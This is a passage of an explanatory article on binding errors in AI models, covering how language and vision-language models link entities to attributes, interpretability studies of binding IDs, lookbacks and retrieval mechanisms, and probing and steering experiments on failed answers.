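# How AI models keep track of which entity a property belongs to, and when they get it wrong

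## What a binding error is

A binding error is a mistake in which an AI model gives one person or thing a property that belongs to another. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of three parked cars, red, white and blue from left to right, and asked "What color is the leftmost car?" If it answers "white", it has named a color that is in the photograph but assigned it to the wrong car. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,580 questions of roughly this kind for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. All seven models they tested made the mistake. Models also make binding errors with text, such as crediting a line to the wrong speaker or including a namesake's criminal conviction in someone's biography.

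The car is an *entity*, meaning any particular person, object, organisation or record that can have properties. Its colour is an *attribute*, as is any role, act or statement that belongs to an entity. *Binding* means representing which attribute belongs to which entity. According to Feng and Steinhardt's *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), a model needs binding whenever it has to reason about two or more things of the same kind. In their example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to link him to Thailand. If it links him to France instead, knowing that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand doesn't help.

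### Why a list of features is not enough

"Anna is a surgeon, Ben is a forger" and "Anna is a forger, Ben is a surgeon" contain the same words. A representation that records only which names and professions occur is the same for both sentences, and no later step can recover who does what from it. The number of possible pairings grows quickly, since n entities can be paired with n distinct attributes in n! ways. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses eight pairs in each test prompt, which gives 40,320 possible pairings, only one of which is correct.

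The same difficulty shows up in the arithmetic that a neural network does. We can write each word as a vector, a short list of numbers: Anna = (1, 0), Ben = (0, 1), surgeon = (1, 0), forger = (0, 1). We then add up the vectors in each sentence.

Anna + surgeon + Ben + forger = (1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2)

Anna + forger + Ben + surgeon = (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 2)

The two sentences have the same sum even if Anna and "surgeon" have different numbers. With a separate position for each of the four words, both sentences add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the superposition catastrophe. It gives the example of a red apple and a green pear, which become indistinguishable from a green apple and a red pear. The paper traces a simple form of the observation to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

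Adding vectors was nevertheless the traditional way for a network to represent several things at once. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a scheme that still adds, but first multiplies each attribute's vector by its owner's. The product is a matrix of every number in one vector times every number in the other. In the table below, each row of a matrix stands for a person and each column for a profession, and a slash separates the rows.

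| Sentence | Anna's product | Ben's product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna surgeon, Ben forger | [1 0 / 0 0] | [0 0 / 0 1] | [1 0 / 0 1] |
| Anna forger, Ben surgeon | [0 1 / 0 0] | [0 0 / 1 0] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

The sums differ, and multiplying each one by Anna's vector shows which property belongs to her. This gives the top row, which is (1, 0), or surgeon, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or forger, for the swapped sentence.

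For a hundred names and a hundred professions, each with its own position, a list needs 200 numbers, but a matrix needs 10,000. Similar names also interfere with each other. If we replace Ben with Anne, a forger whose name has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the sum becomes [1 0.8 / 0 0.6]. Reading it with Anna's vector now gives (1, 0.8), which is surgeon with a good deal of forger mixed in. A readout can still separate the two women, but only if it corrects for the overlap between their vectors.

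The profession also has to multiply the person who holds it. Suppose a designer instead multiplies names by a slot called "name" and professions by a slot called "job", then adds Anna's record to Ben's. The total is the same whichever of them holds which job, so it can't show who does what. Smolensky gives the abstract version with the four strings ax, bx, ay and by. When the slots are "first letter" and "second letter", no choice of vectors can make the four strings fully independent of one another. Present-day language models seem to use a different method, adding a shared tag, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID, to a name and its attribute.

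Real scenes allow more than n! possible pairings, because objects share attributes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two descriptions of an image. The "feature code" records whether each colour and each shape appears, and the "object code" records whether each combination appears, such as red square or blue circle. Each test image showed 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Specifying the objects took 39.9 bits of information (one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely), and a perfect feature code supplied only 7.0 of them. With the other 33 bits missing, some eight billion different scenes fit the same feature code.

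People face the same problem and sometimes get it wrong. Treisman and Schmidt named these errors illusory conjunctions in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted 2012). They gave the example of someone who looks at a red rose with green leaves in a gray vase and sees a green rose, a red vase and gray leaves. Henderson and McClelland (2020) describe one of the experiments in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*. Viewers briefly saw four coloured shapes with a black digit on either side, and had to report the digits first and then the shape at a marked spot. Giving that shape a feature of one of the other shapes was a conjunction error, while giving it a feature that appeared nowhere in the display was a feature error. Because a guess can match another shape's colour by chance, only an excess of conjunction errors over feature errors counted as evidence of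 illusory conjunctions. Viewers did make more conjunction errors than feature errors, but the difference disappeared when they no longer had to report the digits.

Treisman proposed that joining features takes focused attention, which the digits had used up. This explanation is contested. Navon and Ehrlich's *Illusory conjunctions* (1995) points out that the two conditions also differed in exposure time, how soon viewers reported and how sure they were of the location. Henderson and McClelland attribute most of the effects in the later literature to crowding, in which nearby objects in peripheral vision interfere with each other's recognition.

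### Which mistakes count

The scoring from 1982 can be applied to machines almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a misbinding if it matches another object of the same class in the picture, and they count wrong answers that match no such object separately.

Go back to Anna the surgeon and Ben the forger. A model that calls Anna a forger, and leaves Ben one as well, has transferred an attribute. If it also makes Ben the surgeon, the two have exchanged attributes, and that is a swap. (Memory researchers use "swap" more loosely. In *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* the word covers any report of another item's feature, with nothing going back the other way.)

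In a conflation, the model treats two entities as one and merges their properties. *Mahānāma* (2025), a test for systems that sort the names in a literary text by character, gives an example in which a system grouped Bhūri and Duryodhana together because the text calls both of them *kaurava*. A single transfer gets one fact wrong, but after a conflation any property of either person can be assigned to the other. The error is hard to spot because the resulting account may be internally consistent.

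Fabrication and misrecognition are different from binding errors. If a model says Anna is a pilot and the text has no pilot in it, the model has fabricated the property, since it is true of no relevant entity. If a model mistakes a maroon car's colour for brown, it has misrecognised the colour of the right car without taking a colour from another one. These errors can be hard to tell apart from the output alone. An invented colour and a misread one can both be a colour that no car has, and if a model misreads an orange car as red when there is a red car next to it, the mistake will look like a binding error.

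Separating binding errors from other mistakes is still useful, because overall accuracy doesn't show how common they are. Two of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus, answered 80.13% and 81.52% of the questions correctly. Gemini gave another object's attribute or position on 5.79% of all questions and Qwen on 9.31%, so the slightly more accurate model made more binding errors. There is also some evidence that binding errors and invention are not strongly related. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) compared how well models answered questions about positions, colours, counts and roles with how often a model was wrong about whether objects were present, and found a correlation of about −0.05 over 200 images. That measurement is noisy because there were only a few questions per image, but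 it makes a strong link unlikely.

A fabrication can look like a binding error. If a model makes up a quotation and attributes it to Anna, the error is a fabrication, because nobody said those words. If Ben had said them, it would be a *misattribution*, the crediting of a real statement or work to the wrong person, which is a binding error. Telling the two apart requires checking whether someone else really said the words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all got it wrong. Knowing that a title is wrong isn't enough to tell whether it was invented or belongs to someone else's thesis.

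A model can also reverse the roles within one event. For example, Anna sued Ben, but the model writes that Ben sued Anna. It identifies both people and the lawsuit correctly. In Smolensky's terms, a structure has roles, and particular things fill them. Anna is the plaintiff and Ben is the defendant, and the model has exchanged these roles, so this is a swap like any other. Chodavarapu's example is "the pants are wearing the man".

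The most awkward case is an attribute that used to be true. Say Anna ran the hospital until 2020 and Ben has run it since. If a model says Anna runs it now, it gives her Ben's post, which is strictly a binding error. It seems better to call this an outdated fact, because Anna did run the hospital and the model is wrong only about when. If the model says Ben ran it in 2015, it gives the attribute to the wrong person, which is clearly a binding error. Ravulapalli and colleagues likewise treat texts in which a later instruction overwrites an earlier pairing as a separate variant of their task.

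### Where the link can fail

A link between an entity and its attribute can break in four places. One is the text given to the model, which may be the only place the link exists. For example, a model can't learn from training where the particular Bob in a prompt lives. Researchers call linking entities to attributes within the given text in-context binding. Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new pairs for every trial so that a name alone gave no hint of what it was paired with.

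Another is stored knowledge, the facts a model learned in training. A model answering from memory has no passage to check its answer against. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which classifies AI models' false statements, lists the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. Edison and the telephone are both real, but Alexander Graham Bell usually gets the credit for inventing it.

Images are a third place, as with the cars. The last is reference, the choice of which real person, thing or record a name stands for. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system for scholarly questions that misread "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then continued with the wrong physics. A model can make this mistake and handle everything afterwards correctly. If an assistant searches the web for one Anna Berg and opens a page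 about another, it may read the page correctly but will still describe the wrong woman to the user.

### The parts of a model that matter here

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Models that read images do much the same with small patches of the picture. The model keeps a set of numbers for each token and updates them in a series of computational steps called *layers*. The numbers for one token at one layer are its *activation*. Activations are computed anew for every input, while the *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay the same. A pairing that exists only in the current text must therefore be stored in the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt note, whereas recalled facts come from the weights.

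*Attention* is the step where a token takes in information from other tokens. The model scores each of those tokens, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the tokens' information using those shares as weights. If "surgeon" is the right word and scores 2, while "forger" scores 0, the shares are e²/(e² + 1) and 1/(e² + 1), or about 0.88 and 0.12. The average still includes some information from "forger", even though "surgeon" scores clearly higher.

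Researchers find out what activations contain by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some fact about the text or image. Huang and colleagues used probes on DINOv2-Large, an image model that produces one token per patch and a summary token for the whole picture. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, identified colours and shapes from the summary token fairly well. But it recovered only 0.8% of the information about which colour went with which shape, beyond what the colours and shapes themselves gave away, so what it could extract was almost a bare list of features. A probe that multiplies pairs of numbers, an operation similar to Smolensky's products, recovered 37.9% from the summary token, and a probe that used attention over the patch tokens recovered 94.1%. The patch tokens therefore held nearly all the information about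 which colour went with which shape, but more than half of it was missing from the summary token.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing activations during a run and observing the answer. Feng and Steinhardt ran a language model on a passage like the one about Alice and Bob, then on a second passage with other names and countries. They replaced the activation of Alice's country in the first run with the activation of a country from the second, left everything else unchanged, and asked their questions again. The model's answer about Alice changed to the country from the second passage, while its answer about Bob stayed the same.

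## How language models link names to properties within a text

Suppose a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then the question "Who loves pie?" The pairing exists only in this text, so the model has to find the answer in its activations. Since 2023, several research groups have used interventions like the one on Alice and Bob to work out how models do this. Early studies mostly used texts with two or three pairs, and one kind of link was enough to explain their results. Studies of longer lists have found that models use at least three kinds of link.

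### A tag for each pair

According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model adds binding IDs as it reads: tag 0 to the activations of "Alice" and "France", and tag 1 to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question about Bob comes, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. The tag doesn't depend on the words, so Carol and Peru would get tag 0 if they came first. (Strictly speaking, each tag is a matched pair of vectors, one for names and one for attributes.)

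Two predictions follow from this account. The first is *factorizability*. If the activation of "France" holds the country, the tag and nothing else that matters, researchers can replace it with the activation of another first-place country, and the model will treat the new country as Alice's. The exchange of Alice's country tested this, and names behave the same way. When Feng and Steinhardt substituted the activations of both a name and a country from the other passage, Meta's LLaMA-30B matched the new name with the new country. When asked about Alice, whose activation had been replaced, it rated all four countries about equally likely.

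The other prediction is *position independence*, meaning that if the model matches tags, the positions of the tagged words shouldn't matter. Models of this type encode word positions in a way that researchers can alter separately, so Feng and Steinhardt could gradually swap the positions of "Alice" and "Bob". A model that relied on position would then have swapped their countries, but the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, no matter whose it was. Feng and Steinhardt attributed this to a general bias towards later words.

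A more direct test changes the tag and leaves the word alone. If tags are simply added, the activation of attribute *a* in pair *k* is

activation(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) stands for the word and b(k) for the tag. Feng and Steinhardt took 500 samples and averaged the difference between second-place and first-place activations. The particular countries average out, which leaves d = b(1) − b(0). Adding d to "France" gives

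f(France) + b(0) + b(1) − b(0) = f(France) + b(1)

so France now has Bob's tag. Subtracting d from "Thailand" gives it Alice's. The model should then exchange the two people's countries, and it did so almost every time. The table shows how often it still gave the original, correct country.

| Tags exchanged on | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
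| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the right answers, because each name again matched its own country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The researchers could therefore produce a swap without changing the text.

Addition preserves the pairing here, unlike in the example of Anna, Ben and their professions, because a language model keeps a separate activation for every token. France plus tag 0 and Thailand plus tag 1 stay apart, so the model never has to recover them from one total.

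The tags also seem fairly general. In a three-pair version of the capitals task, where guessing gives 33%, tags taken from the task itself gave 88% accuracy. Tags from a text about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies, whose attributes were several tokens long, gave only 47%. Mixtures of two tags often worked too, so the vectors don't have to be ones the model would produce itself. But when two tags were very similar, accuracy on a two-pair text fell to about 50%, which is chance. Giving two people nearly the same tag is therefore one way a model could make a binding error. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, so even models that have binding IDs don't always use them.

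### Order information and lookbacks

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag largely encodes a position in a sequence. Their texts listed seven pairs, starting with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with a question about what one of the boxes contained. They collected the activations of the box letters in the question and looked for the directions in which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one direction in the order in which the text had introduced the boxes.

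Dai and colleagues then shifted the activation of "Z" along that direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map", the third object in the list. A third step still gave "map", and a fourth gave "string", skipping the coat in between. They explain the uneven progress by saying that each place in the order covers a range on a continuous scale, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

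This finding is compatible with position independence. The order of mention determines which tag a pair gets, and afterwards the model uses the tag. Feng and Steinhardt moved words that already had their tags, and the tags moved with them.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this order information through the layers of Llama-3-70B and described a pattern called a *lookback*. The model stores information (the payload) on a word, next to an address. It also copies the address to a later word where that information is needed, and this copy serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload to the later word.

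In one test story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. The model finds the answer in two steps called lookbacks. The *binding lookback* starts from "second character, second object" and returns "second drink". The *answer lookback* starts from "second drink" and returns "coffee".

To test this, the researchers used another story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They ran the model on it and copied the activation of the prompt's last token into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation held the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so the copied activation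 probably encoded something like "first drink". Copying other activations showed that the character and object words encoded their own order in layers 20 to 34, and that this information reached the drink words in layers 33 to 38.

Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories for each experiment, all with questions the model had answered correctly. Their results show how the model gets such questions right, but not what happens when it gets them wrong. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of images, starts from the same reliance on order.

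### Three ways to retrieve an answer

In a list of two or three name-property pairs, every pair is at or next to an end of the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs and concluded that order alone doesn't explain how models link names to properties. They distinguish three mechanisms.

The *positional* mechanism is the one from the earlier work. The model identifies which clause the question concerns, such as the second, and returns the name or food in that clause.

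The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question to find what was paired with it. For the question "What does Ann love?", the model retrieves the food paired with "Ann", wherever the pair appears in the list.

The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. It exists because a token in a language model can take in information only from the tokens before it. "Pie" comes after "Ann", so its activation can include the fact that it goes with Ann, and a search for "Ann" will find it. But a search for "pie" won't find "Ann" directly, because the activation of "Ann" can't include information about a later word.

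Here, then, is how a model answers "Who loves pie?":

1. When it reads "Ann", it computes an activation that includes her name and her place in the list.
2. When it reads "pie", attention copies a pointer to "Ann" into the activation of "pie".
3. When it reads "pie" again in the question, attention finds the earlier "pie" and picks up the pointer.
4. At the last token of the prompt, the model combines the pointer with what it has about the clause's position, goes back to "Ann" and gives her name.

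The researchers tested the third step in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by blocking attention. When they blocked the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token right after that occurrence, accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the word in the question from attending to any of the names and objects in the list, so the word "Ann" is enough by itself for the model to start searching for Ann's food.

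#### One intervention, three predictions

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a pair of texts that make the mechanisms lead to different answers. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation of the last token from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

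| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The person named Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

"Pie" is also the right answer to the second text, so the researchers might have copied the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, they changed the second text to say that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in the original. If the activation held the answer, the model should have output "cod", but it didn't. When they copied the activation one layer later, it did, so the model had converted the pointer into the answer by then.

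The study tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two of the models on all ten tasks. The pattern was much the same throughout. In a list of 20, the models followed position when it pointed to the beginning or end, but position accounted for only about 20% of their answers in the middle.

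The model switched mainly to the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its clause, as with "Who loves pie?", and to the lexical mechanism when it came last. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms exactly but were close to the position that the copied activation referred to, often a few entries away. The model was still using approximate information about that position.

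The 20% comes from a test designed to set the mechanisms against each other, so it is not an accuracy score. In an ordinary list, the mechanisms all point to the same answer. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other two, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer they both pointed to. When the researchers removed the word that the lexical or reflexive pointer referred to, the model relied on position, and its answers were scattered around the correct place in the list. This suggests that if those pointers fail in the middle of a long list, the model will tend to give someone the property of another person nearby in the list. However, the researchers didn't study mistakes that models make on their own.

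#### Combining the mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the three together in a formula that gives every item *i* in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the *w*'s are weights fitted to the data. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve around *p* whose width, σ, is greatest when *p* is near the middle of the list. In the example with four foods, *p* = 2, *l* = 1 and *r* = 3. Jam gets the peak value of the bell curve. Ale and pie each get a separate bonus plus a smaller value from the curve, and tea gets only a value from the curve's tail.

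They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on the music task, using 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. They compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on combinations they had held back. Similarity ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical.

| Prediction | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
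| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position as a single exact place | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.50 |
| Position only, as a single exact place | 0.44 |

The paper's abstract reports the 0.95 as 95% agreement. It measures how similar the probabilities are, not how often the formula gets the answer right. Position alone does worse than treating all items as equally likely because it assigns all the probability to one item, which is usually the wrong one in the middle of the list.

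The earlier experiments still hold, because with two or three pairs, position is distinct and predicts the answers well. But if a binding ID is mainly a place in the order, it can't work equally well for every pair in a long list. Under the revised account, reliability also depends on the direction of the question, since the model retrieves the same fact differently for "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?"

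### What makes binding IDs emerge

Language models develop binding IDs during training, without anyone building them in. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated what makes them appear by training small networks from scratch with different training data and architectures. In their binding task, the network had to continue sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so memorising the pairings would not help.

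Researchers tested for binding IDs by averaging the activation at the final word across questions about the first pair, doing the same for the second pair, and then replacing one average with the other. If the network uses a general tag, it should now give the other pair's attribute, even for names not used to compute the averages. The *flip rate* is how often the network gives the other pair's attribute after this replacement.

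The flip rate was 100% when any token could serve as a name or an attribute, and 44% when each token had played only one of these roles in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies.

Li and Webb ran most of their tests on a related task, in which the network sees a pattern such as "dog cat dog" and must complete "sun moon" in the same way. On this task, the flip rate measures whether the network has a general representation of the pattern. It was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100, it was 5% with two patterns and 95% with ten. The networks with the 5% flip rate still reached at least 95% accuracy. They apparently relied on statistics about particular tokens, and a general mechanism appeared only after much more training. So a network can give the right answers for quite some time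 without the mechanism it would need to handle unfamiliar cases.

Architecture mattered much less. A network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. It is less clear what this result means, because any network that solves a two-pair task has to represent in some form which pair the question is about. Swapping that information would flip the answer whether or not the network tags names and attributes as a language model does. Li and Webb leave open how the network without attention solves the task.

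It is unclear how the result applies to real training data. In ordinary text, "Alice" is nearly always a name and "tall" nearly always an attribute, which resembles the condition with the 44% flip rate. Yet large models trained on such text have clear binding IDs. Perhaps the variety of sentences makes up for these fixed roles, as the extra patterns did in the other task, but the study didn't test this for binding.

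### From template sentences to ordinary prose

Almost all of this evidence comes from sentences generated from templates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested text closer to ordinary prose. They gave each clause in a list one of 12 phrasings, such as "was left in" or "ended up in", and got the same results. They also inserted filler sentences between the clauses. The pattern held up well at first, but the lexical mechanism weakened as the text grew. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. They suggest that this may be why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

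Real texts also often contain more than one fact about a person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They found a kind of grid in the activations of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with the order of the people along one side and the order of the relations along the other. "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person and second relation. Shifting an activation along one side of the grid made the model favour the answer from the corresponding cell, and disturbing the grid lowered accuracy far more than disturbing random directions.

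Some of these passages were fairly natural, but another language model had written them. In a collection of real documents, the researchers found the grid only where the text resembled their training examples. A word can also be linked to two people at once, such as the name of a food that Alice prepares and Bob eats. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open models struggle to encode both links on that word.

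Models answer questions about simple stories very well. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested people and models on short narratives about someone tidying a room, with up to four objects moving between drawers, bags and boxes. People naming an object's final location under time pressure were right 75% of the time. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect, and on an easier version of the test even Pythia-410M, with 410 million, did about as well as people. Replacing the objects with made-up words changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where objects usually go. These stories also came from templates, though, and Drożdż and Heilbron note that answers alone can't show whether models use the same mechanisms here as in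 the box sentences.

Stories also differ from lists in that facts change along the way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of boxes and then instructions to put in, remove or move objects. At the last token before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B could identify the contents of the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for each object's location were right less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only once it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running inventory.

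This shortcut causes errors when the text removes something. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks an object as removed regardless of which box it was in. The standard test doesn't reveal this, because each object appears in only one box. So they wrote texts with a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removed the one in Box 0 and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%, although erasing the mark often brought it back. When the text moved an object from one box to another, the smaller model omitted it 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%. Both did worst when the text said to remove a hat from a box that had never contained it. The hat should have stayed in Box 3, but the smaller model omitted it in 84% of cases and the larger one in 49%.

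## Why a model can hold the right link and still answer wrongly

Suppose a text says that Anna is a surgeon and Ben is a forger, and a model answers that Ben is a surgeon. The link between Ben and "forger" may be absent from the model's activations. It may also be present but unused, so that a probe can read it but it doesn't affect the answer. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but someone would have to supply an absent link again, while an unused one might only need more influence on the output.

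### Information that serves some questions and not others

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey describe information that a model uses for some questions and ignores for others. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 10,000 texts that each described eight characters in turn, with one trait per character. From the activations at the end of each sentence, a probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. The probe weights for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so the model encodes the two differently. Bogdan and Lindsey call these encodings the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations on Bob's sentence therefore contain both Bob's trait and Alice's.

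To find out what the copy does, the researchers changed it and checked the effect on the model's answers, using 200 short lists for each kind of question. Changing the copied information about Alice affected the answers to "Who came after Alice?" and to whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. It had practically no effect on whether the model said anyone was tall, or on which character it named as tall. The copy contains enough to answer both of these questions, but the model used Alice's own sentence instead. So calling a piece of information used or unused makes little sense without saying for which question.

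Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote sentences that put two links on one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Neither verb in the first sentence has an object until the model reaches "food", so it has to connect that word with Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming at once. The model then had to complete a phrase such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word. There were 100 such texts with four questions each, and two control wordings:

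- Separated: "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
- Flipped: "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob."

The flipped version still has one object and two people, but the model can store each link on a different name.

Guessing between food and drinks gives 50%, so a model can score 75% while losing half of the links. If it stores only one person's link on each object word, it answers half of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, getting half of those right.

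Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated sentences and did much better on the flipped ones, so neither the vocabulary nor the number of facts explains the errors.

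The models had to answer immediately. When a model has room to reason, it often rewrites the sentence in the separated form first. The test also measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the failing models never stored the second link or stored it and couldn't retrieve it. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the newer models get the answer right.

### Reading the right answer when the model gets it wrong

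Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters and looked inside them on the trials they failed. Each text paired eight nouns with eight action words, continued with 64 random tokens, and ended with a request for one noun's action word. The researchers used a third of the texts to train a probe, a third to choose which layer it read, and a third to test it.

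Two models made too few mistakes to measure. On the other 14 models' failed trials, the probe was right 32% of the time on average, which is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight action words at random (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6 points). Its accuracy varied widely between models. The probe was right on 65% of OPT-1.3B's failures and 64% of Pythia-1.4B's, but on only 14% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's and 8% of Pythia-410M's. There is little sign that the last two models had the answer.

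Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs it takes for a model's recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. The number was between three and six for Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, whereas Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's maximum of 24. Pythia-1.4B was therefore well past that point with eight pairs, yet the right answer was readable in most of its failures, so poor recall doesn't mean that the pairs are gone, at least in that model.

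A probe might score well by detecting which words occur in the text, or which came last, rather than how they are paired. To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the pairing would have scored 0.125. The actual probe scored 0.371 higher on average and beat 0.125 in 15 of the 16 models. This is good evidence that the probe detects pairings, but weaker evidence about the models' failures, because the control also included questions they answered correctly.

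The model is more likely to be wrong when the probe disagrees with it. The researchers used this to score each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe and the model disagreed. They evaluated the score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The new score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence without the comparison added almost nothing (0.003). The new score's advantage over a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible answers was only 0.025, with an interval that included zero. That measure needs no probe, so the practical gain from using one may be small.

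### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may read a signal that plays no part in the model's answers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small networks that process sequences of brackets. Probes of the activations could read how deeply the brackets were nested, a distance, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the depth and the distance barely changed performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

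Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to meet this objection by *steering*, which means adding a vector to an activation to push the model towards another answer. They changed the activation *h* at the end of the question to

h′ = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · u

where ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, and *u* is a vector of length 1. It points from the average activation for the model's answer to the average activation for the probe's answer. If the two agree, nothing changes. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so when the probe is wrong, it can push a right answer towards a wrong one.

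The researchers tested eight models on texts with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 0.168 on average. The last column of the table shows the results of replacing the probe's answer with the correct one.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired with the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
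| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
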